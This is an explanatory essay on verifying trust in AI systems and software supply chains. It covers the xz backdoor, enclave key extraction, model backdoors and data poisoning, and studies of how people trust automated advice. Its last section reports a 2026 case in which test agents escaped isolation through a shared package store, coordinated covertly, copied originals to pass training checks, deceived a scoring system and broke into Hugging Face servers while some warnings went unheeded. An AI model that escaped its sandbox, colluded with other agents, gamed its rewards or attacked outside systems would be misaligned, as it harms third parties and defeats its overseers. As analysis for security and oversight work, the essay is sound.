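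In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Evron objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that other components can be treated as part of the "compiler" and tested too. Evron is right that the chain ends somewhere, but the test makes attacking the tools so much harder that other risks deserve more of the law firm's attention.

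### An author who meant harm

A compiler that translates source code correctly will also translate any back door in it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a software security meeting where participants discussed whom users have to trust. Users of closed software must trust the vendor, while users of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, must trust the code and the process that delivers it. In the xz case, an attacker gained control of both by becoming one of the program's maintainers.

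Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, although nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021. The following year, an account under another name complained about slow releases, and Collin replied that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. By December 2022, Jia Tan could apparently approve changes alone.

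In 2023, Jia Tan became a contact for xz at a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, and requested that the service switch off a feature that a back door in xz would later use. The service's software labelled the request ready for approval because it came from a maintainer, and a Google engineer approved it. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz containing the hidden back door, through which anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on affected servers. Another account then pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

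Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz attack. The release archive contained the attacker's script, so everyone who rebuilt xz from that archive would have got the same backdoored binary.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) describes how a Linux distribution could automatically compare a program built from its release archive with one built from the public repository. Comparing the source files would raise too many false alarms, because honest developers often add manuals and set-up scripts to an archive. Malka's test ignores such additions unless they change the binary. Many packages could benefit from this test, since Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of about 61 important Debian packages came straight from the repository's automatic archive. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests separating the stages of a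 build, which would have kept the material hidden in xz's test files out of the finished program.

An attacker could defeat Malka's comparison by putting the entire back door in the repository, since both builds would then contain it. Someone would have to find it by reading the code. Projects can require a second person to approve every change, but this does little if one attacker controls both accounts. Lins and colleagues discuss checking maintainers' identities, although criminals can steal identities and some honest developers need to stay anonymous. They also recommend paying maintainers properly. A maintainer with a secure income has more time to review code and costs more to bribe.

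Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door because remote logins on his test machines were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after that version's release, when most distributions that had adopted it had done so only in test versions.

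Luck played a part, since Freund might have missed a back door that ran faster. But he could trace the delay into xz because he had the code and the release archive. A customer of a closed product might have noticed the same delay but been unable to trace it. Lins and colleagues add that many experts who studied the case believe similar attacks are possible in closed software, where fewer people can investigate them.

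### Keys inside the chip

Diverse double-compiling works because two files are easy to compare. Wheeler points out that checking whether a finished chip matches its design is much harder. Attestation depends on such a chip and on a secret key inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements about which program a machine is running.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their claim that they could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of its operating system. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to *Attestable Audit*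 (2026).

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fix. But AMD can go further than it promises when it chooses, since its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access and fell outside what the technology was meant to prevent.

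The chipmakers' position is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger, because data centres have locks and guards. But the law firm also wants attestation to protect it from the vendor. If the vendor keeps the servers on its own premises, it has the physical access the attack requires, so the firm's check offers little protection against a determined vendor.

*Attestable Audit* therefore recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, host the machines. The firm would still need to know that the machine is there, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. It proposes a second signed statement, backed by the cloud provider, that places the machine in the provider's data centre. The provider then becomes part of the trusted computing base. The vendor would need the provider's help to cheat, and the provider's reputation gives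 it a reason not to attack its own machines.

Apple requires keys from two independent chip vendors for a similar purpose, but the second vendor's chip adds little if its security relies on the first vendor's. The Hacker News reports, for example, that the TEE.fail researchers used extracted processor keys to get round the protections on Nvidia's AI chips.

### Knowing which model runs

Even if the tools, the authors and the chips are all sound, the firm knows which model reads the merger papers but not what the model will do with them.

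Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, considered which claims about AI outsiders can check. Many companies were then publishing ethical principles, which were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had followed them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. In one of their examples, which is close to the law firm's problem, a user wants to verify how well an AI system that translates sensitive documents protects privacy.

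The 2020 paper "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" uses a definition of "verifiable claim" that is much looser than mathematical proof, and even "the assistant never leaks" meets it. Its recommendations include outside audits, secure hardware for AI chips and research into interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It also warns that people cannot verify every important claim. Attestation has since made it much easier to check which program is running, but a claim about a model's behaviour needs other evidence.

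Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers (weights) that the model learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion weights and can run on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with such a machine can test the model in private, alter it and examine its internal activity.

Nobody can test a model on every possible input. If a model divides text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a set of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer could hide a back door that no practical amount of testing would find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with the weights couldn't detect it. Open weights also help attackers, who can try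 out hidden instructions on a private copy until one works.

An outsider who has a model's weights may still be unable to check an answer by running the same question again. Even when the operator has switched off deliberate randomness, the model can give different answers because the server groups requests differently and so adds numbers in a different order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a 235-billion-weight model one question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After he fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 were the same. A similar change made a smaller model about 60 per cent slower.

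The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the training data and the weights of its OLMo models. Its tool OLMoTrace (2025) searches several trillion tokens in seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Because a model may repeat text from its training data, a client could use such a tool to check whether her contract was in the data.

To prove that the published data produced the weights, somebody would have to repeat the training. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training its 671-billion-weight model V3 at about $5.6 million, and a second run might not give identical weights. Reading the data also may not reveal how a model will behave. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever the input contained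 a certain phrase. These documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, so a person reading it could easily miss them.

A vendor can prove which model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the vendor ran the calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. Checking it doesn't require trusting the chip that ran the model.

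Many of these proofs turn a long calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, the chance of picking one where they agree is below one in 10³². One random test can therefore replace a very large number of individual checks. Further cryptography stops the prover from changing the polynomials after seeing the chosen point, and keeps the weights hidden.

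The proofs take a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported about 150 seconds for each token from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that rate, proving a 600-token memo would take 25 hours, while producing it takes seconds. More machines would shorten the wait, and a firm could ask for proofs of only a few memos chosen at random. But even an instant proof would establish only that an answer came from the correct model, which could still have leaked a clause.

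Interpretability is the only one of the four that is meant to explain why a model behaves as it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the company said that analysing even a few dozen words took a person hours. At three hours each, two million prompts would take 3,000 working years. Researchers have since used less laborious methods to look for particular things, such as internal signs of test awareness in Anthropic's newer models, but these may miss anything nobody thought to look for.

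Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much access helps auditors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and a test with one planted goal can't show how often auditors would find one that arose unintentionally.

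The vendor can avoid part of the problem by making claims about the ordinary program around the model. An expert can confirm from the code that this program follows the principle of least privilege, but cannot tell from it what the model will put in a letter it has permission to write.

### Who looks, and what they understand

Publishing something does not mean that anyone reads or understands it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002. She observed that public institutions had become far more open, but people did not seem to trust them more. She considered deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy. Openness can even make deception easier by giving people more material than they can sort. To place trust well, people need to be able to assess what they are told.

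The vendor could send the client whose medical report the firm uploaded a link to a log of digests and 200,000 lines of code. She would have more information but would be no better able to judge whether her report is safe.

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that transparency can damage the work it is supposed to improve. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If the public demands a justification for every decision, experts may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or make only decisions they can defend to people without their training. Nguyen accepts that transparency helps to expose bias and corruption, but thinks it also does some harm to expertise.

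An auditor might face this pressure if she senses from long experience that the assistant's summaries hint too strongly at what other files contain, but can't easily measure it. Her public report might instead count the sentences that the assistant copied word for word. If the vendor then trains the assistant to copy less, the score could improve while the hints remain.

Both arguments are weak against the automatic part of public verification. When a phone compares two digests, the user doesn't have to understand them and no expert has to defend a judgement. The arguments matter most for reports about what a program or model does, because one person has to make a judgement and another has to decide whether to believe it.

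The client doesn't have to make that judgement herself if a few competent people can make it for her, and firms can share the cost. The review of Google's service took 100 working days. At an assumed $2,000 a day, a similar review of the assistant would cost $200,000, which is too much for most firms but only $500 each if 400 of them shared it. Each firm may still hope that the others will pay, so public code can go unread for years unless someone funds the reading.

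The checkers may be careless or dishonest too, but other people can repeat their work if the evidence is public. Freund described himself as "not a security researcher", but nobody had to take his word about xz. He said which files to look at, a colleague had already extracted the hidden code, and another had written a script to help people check whether their machines were affected. Outsiders can't check an auditor's work this way when the auditor examines a vendor's secret code under a confidentiality agreement.

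A report of no flaws is harder to confirm than a report of a flaw, because it gives readers nothing specific to check. Clients can test an auditor by planting flaws, much as researchers test methods for detecting hidden misconduct by training a model to misbehave covertly. If the auditor finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, she probably misses about one in ten flaws of that kind.

People being tested should know that a test is possible. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteers who maintain the core of Linux would notice deliberately flawed changes, which the researchers sent under false names. When the volunteers found out, they banned contributions from the university and reviewed 435 of its earlier ones. An auditor and her clients can avoid such a dispute by agreeing beforehand that some versions will contain planted flaws and that she won't be told which.

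## Experiments and surveys: which evidence moves people

Lawyers at a firm might avoid an AI assistant because it once misquoted a clause, even if the firm had a sealed machine, a clean record and a tested auditor. They might also use it all day without any such evidence. Psychologists have studied both reactions, at first with formulas and robots and more recently with language models.

Some studies measure what people say about trusting a system and others measure what they do, so the results are easy to misread. Lee and See describe an operator who trusted an autopilot but left it off. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements about equally after advice from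 either.

Actual reliance also differs from justified reliance. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One lawyer accepts exactly those 80 answers, while another accepts 80 at random, of which about 64 are right and 16 wrong. A study that counts only how often people follow advice would score the two lawyers the same. But if a lawyer can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and would get only 60 right on her own, she does best to accept all 100. Whether her reliance is justified therefore depends on her alternatives and on what she could find out by checking.

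### Abandoning a good forecaster and following a bad robot

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from application files how well real business students had done, a task a statistical model also performed. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, some made 15 predictions and saw the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. In other versions, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers or chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

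In all five studies, which involved 2,367 people, the model forecast more accurately than people did. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent had seen the model do better, and they too were among the least likely to choose it.

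Confidence in the model fell after people saw its errors. In the first study, confidence averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model. Seeing human errors didn't consistently lower confidence in human forecasts. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human's forecasts.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since it missed a student's true position by about 22 percentiles on average and people may have expected better. The mistake was to switch to human forecasts, which missed by about 27. People who had seen only the model's errors didn't know how badly they would do themselves, but those who had seen both could compare the two.

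The participants were mostly students and paid online volunteers. They had at most $10 at stake and had to choose one forecaster for every round. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The law firm's staff might likewise accept an assistant whose drafts they can edit, although their acceptance wouldn't show whether the edits improve the drafts.

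An experiment with a robot seems to point the other way. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues had a robot lead each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. It performed badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot when it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

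Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, that went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In further trials, volunteers still followed the robot after it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Some obeyed even when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

If all 13 people in a sample follow a robot that has just failed, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence only that more than 79 per cent of similar people would do the same. The volunteers may also have guessed that a university wouldn't put them in danger.

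Both results can be true because the situations differed. Dietvorst's participants had time to think, saw the correct answer after every forecast, and had an obvious alternative, their own judgement. The volunteers in the corridor had to act quickly, and the robot offered a way out. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. They also report that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, which suggests that the emergency mattered more than any general attitude to robots.

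Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, found both tendencies in the research they reviewed. They use the term "automation bias" for deferring to a machine when information conflicts, and list people's expertise, attention and tolerance of risk among the explanations for why people sometimes do so. Everett and colleagues likewise report that people are more likely to trust AI when a task leaves them less attention to spare.

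### The same question with language models

People who work with a language model usually aren't told the correct answer afterwards. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested what people do in that situation in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly varied whether the chatbot answered correctly. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Time pressure in one later experiment, and payment with feedback in another, changed how well people did but didn't remove the pattern.

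These figures are worrying if the chatbot is often wrong, but they don't prove that consulting it was foolish. If it is right with probability *q*, the average gain from having it is 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points, which is positive if *q* exceeds 37.5 per cent. Leading models solve puzzles of this kind far more often than that. Consulting the chatbot was therefore sensible in general, but the participants failed to notice particular wrong answers that they could have caught with a minute's arithmetic.

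Experts can make the same error. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The study was small and didn't involve real patients, but it gives the law firm a reason not to assume that a training course will make its lawyers catch the assistant's mistakes.

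The newer experiments therefore confirm the robot result more than the forecasting result. They don't overturn the latter, because participants rarely saw a long series of errors beside the correct answers. A partner might stop using the assistant after seeing it misquote three clauses, but keep using it despite a hundred leaks that nobody noticed.

### Why bad news counts for more

People react strongly to visible failures in institutions too. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In the survey behind the claim, 103 students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news changed their trust much more than good news did. One of Slovic's explanations was that failures are usually definite events,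 such as accidents, while success consists of long periods in which nothing happens.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, which found evidence that people's reactions depend on their initial trust as well as the type of news. A client who already likes the vendor may explain away a leak that would make another client leave. All these surveys asked people how they thought they would react, and none measured whether anyone stopped buying a product.

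The asymmetry is not always a bias. Suppose the law firm thinks its assistant is either good, leaking one document in 100,000, or bad, leaking one in 1,000. A leak is 100 times as likely from a bad assistant, so a single leak multiplies by 100 the odds that the assistant is bad. One clean document reduces those odds by only about 0.1 per cent, so the assistant would have to handle about 4,650 more documents cleanly to cancel one leak.

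A single failure is weaker evidence when failures are common. Any forecaster of students' careers misses often, so one more miss is little evidence of which forecaster is better. Dietvorst's participants may have been applying a habit that makes sense for rare failures, such as leaks and plane crashes, to a task in which everyone errs often.

### Repairing trust after a failure

What a company says after a failure can also affect how much people trust it, and the type of failure matters. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 business students a filmed interview with a job applicant, an accountant accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's gains. Depending on the version, she was said either to have not known the rules or to have done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the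 charge and blamed office politics.

An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, and less when it concerned integrity. The difference appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or on a general measure of willingness to take risks with her.

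Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. People accept that a capable person can make a mistake, so admitting an error does little harm to trust and the promise to improve is believable. But they assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so admitting to cheating convinces them that the person is dishonest, and later good behaviour does little to change their minds. In a second experiment, where the applicant's guilt or innocence was revealed afterwards, trust recovered better if she had apologised when guilty and denied the charge when innocent.

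Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, argue that silence combines the disadvantages of apology and denial, because it leaves the suspicion of guilt in place and offers no promise of improvement. Two laboratory studies with people from two countries supported this argument. Fuoli et al. describe the difference between competence and integrity as a consistent experimental finding.

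These experiments used strangers with no shared history, and people may judge a company or a machine differently. If the findings do carry over, the vendor should apologise when a bug puts one client's clause in another's draft, and deny the charge when a newspaper accuses its staff of selling files. But a guilty vendor has the same reason to deny the charge as an innocent one, so the denial may restore trust without giving the firm any evidence, unless there is a record of who opened the files that the vendor can't alter. With such a record, the vendor would also risk the outcome of the second experiment, in which a false denial came to light.

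Clients may not know which type of failure they are seeing. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals, and report that both affect people's overall trust. If an assistant marks a confidentiality check as passed without running it, a lawyer could call that a bug or a lie. If Kim and colleagues are right, which she calls it would affect how easily the vendor could regain her trust.

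### How much explanation helps

Onora O'Neill doubted that openness by itself makes people trust more. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec examined a version of this question in an online course where students graded one another's essays and a statistical method then corrected the grades for harsh or careless graders. He randomly gave 103 students one of three amounts of information and asked how well they understood the system, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. He combined the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

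| What students saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the method corrects it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original grades and the corrections | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The medium explanation, which described the method, closed the trust gap between disappointed and satisfied students, but adding data reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the data either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade. The exact figures are uncertain because each cell had only about 17 students on average. The medium explanation also included a persuasive claim, that the method corrected for bias. The experiment doesn't show whether disappointed students' grades were fair, so we can't tell whether the trust that the explanation restored was justified.

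Everett and colleagues say later evidence is mixed on whether explanations increase trust in AI. But more trust isn't necessarily what a user needs. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

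Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people might accept an AI's wrong answers despite explanations because reading an explanation is often as much work as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports five studies with 731 people, most of which used mazes and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less, and higher pay for correct answers encouraged people to check, as the rule for checking predicts. Few explanations are as easy to check as a line through a maze, since anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall.

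Experiments with language models support both findings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but didn't make it more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was, people's confidence became a better guide to its accuracy.

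An assistant that cites page 212 therefore helps a lawyer only if she turns to that page, and people often don't check sources. The Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summary on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were presumably too trivial for a click to be worth the trouble, but that doesn't excuse a lawyer who fails to check the merger papers.

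### What people ask of institutions

Surveys are the main evidence on how people respond to institutional design. The largest, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Willingness to trust AI was higher for healthcare than for generative AI or personnel management. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and 43 per cent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Eighty-three per cent said they would be more willing to trust a system with assurance mechanisms, such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent verification.

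The last figure shows that people like the idea of assurance, but not how much it would change their behaviour, because a respondent loses nothing by agreeing that a safeguard would reassure her. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This is also self-reported, but it suggests that many people who want independent verification in general skip the checks they could do themselves.

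Other surveys from 2025 also found that people want outside control. In a poll of Americans by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. But people trust some regulators more than others. Across 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Whether a regulator's certificate reassures or alarms clients may therefore depend on their country.

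The experiment in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) comes closer to measuring behaviour because it asked whether people would use a product. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others. A certification label increased trust and stated willingness to use an AI product, for both minor and serious decisions. The products were imaginary, so participants couldn't check whether the label was true.

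A seal can give visitors a bad reason to trust a website. Companies paid TRUSTe for a seal certifying how they handled personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using independent ratings of which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe didn't keep them out. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

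Appearances can mislead people about confidentiality even without a false certificate. In *Strangers on a Plane* (2011), Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein used websites that looked either professional or frivolous to ask students about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Students admitted more on the frivolous site, although it gave them less reason to expect protection. The researchers suggest that only the professional design reminded students of privacy. A friendly chat window might similarly draw admissions from a client who would hesitate over a formal consent form, though the experiment didn't test chat windows.

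### Where the response departs from the evidence

People respond to all three bases, but often to a sign of each rather than to the evidence itself. They rely on a seal instead of finding out whether an institution can punish failures, on an explanation instead of checking for themselves, and on a memorable failure instead of the failure rate. These signs are useful when they closely match the facts. A public leak is strong evidence against an assistant that should almost never leak, and a seal is good evidence if the certifier inspects applicants and expels bad ones. But vendors can improve the signs without improving the product, for example by lengthening an explanation or buying a lenient certificate.

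The largest departure concerns failures that nobody sees. A lawyer can adjust her reliance on an assistant that misquotes clauses, because she will eventually find a misquotation. But she may trust it to keep secrets just as much whether it leaks them or not. Regular tests with planted secrets would give her evidence to react to if the firm published the results. The firm should report the number of tests as well as the number of leaks.

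None of these experiments asked people to judge an attestation or a transparency log. The results on mazes and sources suggest that people would use such evidence if doing so took almost no effort, and Pew's figure suggests that even one click can be too much. That favours automatic checks like those in web browsers and Apple's phones, which bring users' behaviour into line with the evidence even if their trust doesn't reflect it.

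## Case reports from 2026: the three bases under strain

AI developers also rely on their own models and have more evidence about these models than any client could collect. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI had an isolated test environment, two months of observations and written records of the agents' reasoning.

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a program through a specified flaw, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation.

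Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, carried out that investigation with OpenAI's agreement. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

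From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

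### Isolation: one shared service

OpenAI meant to separate the agents from the internet, from one another and from its own systems. All three separations failed at an internal store of software packages. The agents needed the store to install ordinary programs, and many test runs shared it. The store could also fetch material from outside, which gave the agents an indirect route to the internet even though OpenAI had closed the direct one.

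The store was therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though it only delivered software. Lampson's confined programs leaked in much the same way, through facilities they shared with other programs. The law firm's sealed assistant would have this weakness if it fetched updates from a server that other clients' assistants also used.

Communication between the agents made each flaw more serious. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out by itself. If they can't communicate, about one gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 can get out, because only one needs to find a way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

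OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. The internal model had done part of its training while agents could use an earlier board, and OpenAI believes the training rewarded improvised communication. Lampson's total isolation required a program to keep no memory between runs. Training is a form of memory, so a model can keep a habit it learned through one leak after engineers have closed that leak.

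### Record: the warnings that staff saw

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company's own account describes three occasions before the attack when staff noticed something:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account mentions no action |
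| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of the store | Rebuilt the store, closed the flaws they had found and resumed testing two days later |

On 27 June, staff correctly identified the source of the alert but let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. People expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so knowing the source may have reassured them. On 5 July, they treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. Neither diagnosis prompted them to ask what the agents would do next.

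The evidence was also scattered. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or its significance, although on-call staff had found it the week before. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agents will persistently look for ways out, and that such agents are eight times as likely as ordinary faults to produce an incident like those in the table. If the incidents are independent evidence, one raises the chance to 30 per cent, two raise it to 77 per cent and three to 96 per cent. But if three teams each hear of only one incident, each team's estimate stays at 30 per cent.

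The problem didn't show in the models' training scores either. OpenAI's later review describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got hold of the original and copied it exactly, and the training system rewarded the copy. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Because each undetected cheat counted as a success, the scores alone would have shown only improvement.

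Even specialists could underestimate such warnings. One of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other, but assumed they might be a garbled description of something ordinary, such as agents occasionally coming across one another's files.

The warnings are easier to pick out now than they were in June. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many alerts its staff handled in those weeks. If there were thousands, even a careful team would have dismissed some that mattered. But the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over a server used to confine them was a clear warning, and a good reason to keep the tests switched off until somebody understood why it had happened.

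### Verification: who read the records

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and these agents explicitly described their attempts to deceive the scoring system. But the company had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on its staff's use of coding agents, and monitored research tests much less. The alert on 19 July came from a security tool that detected unusual account activity.

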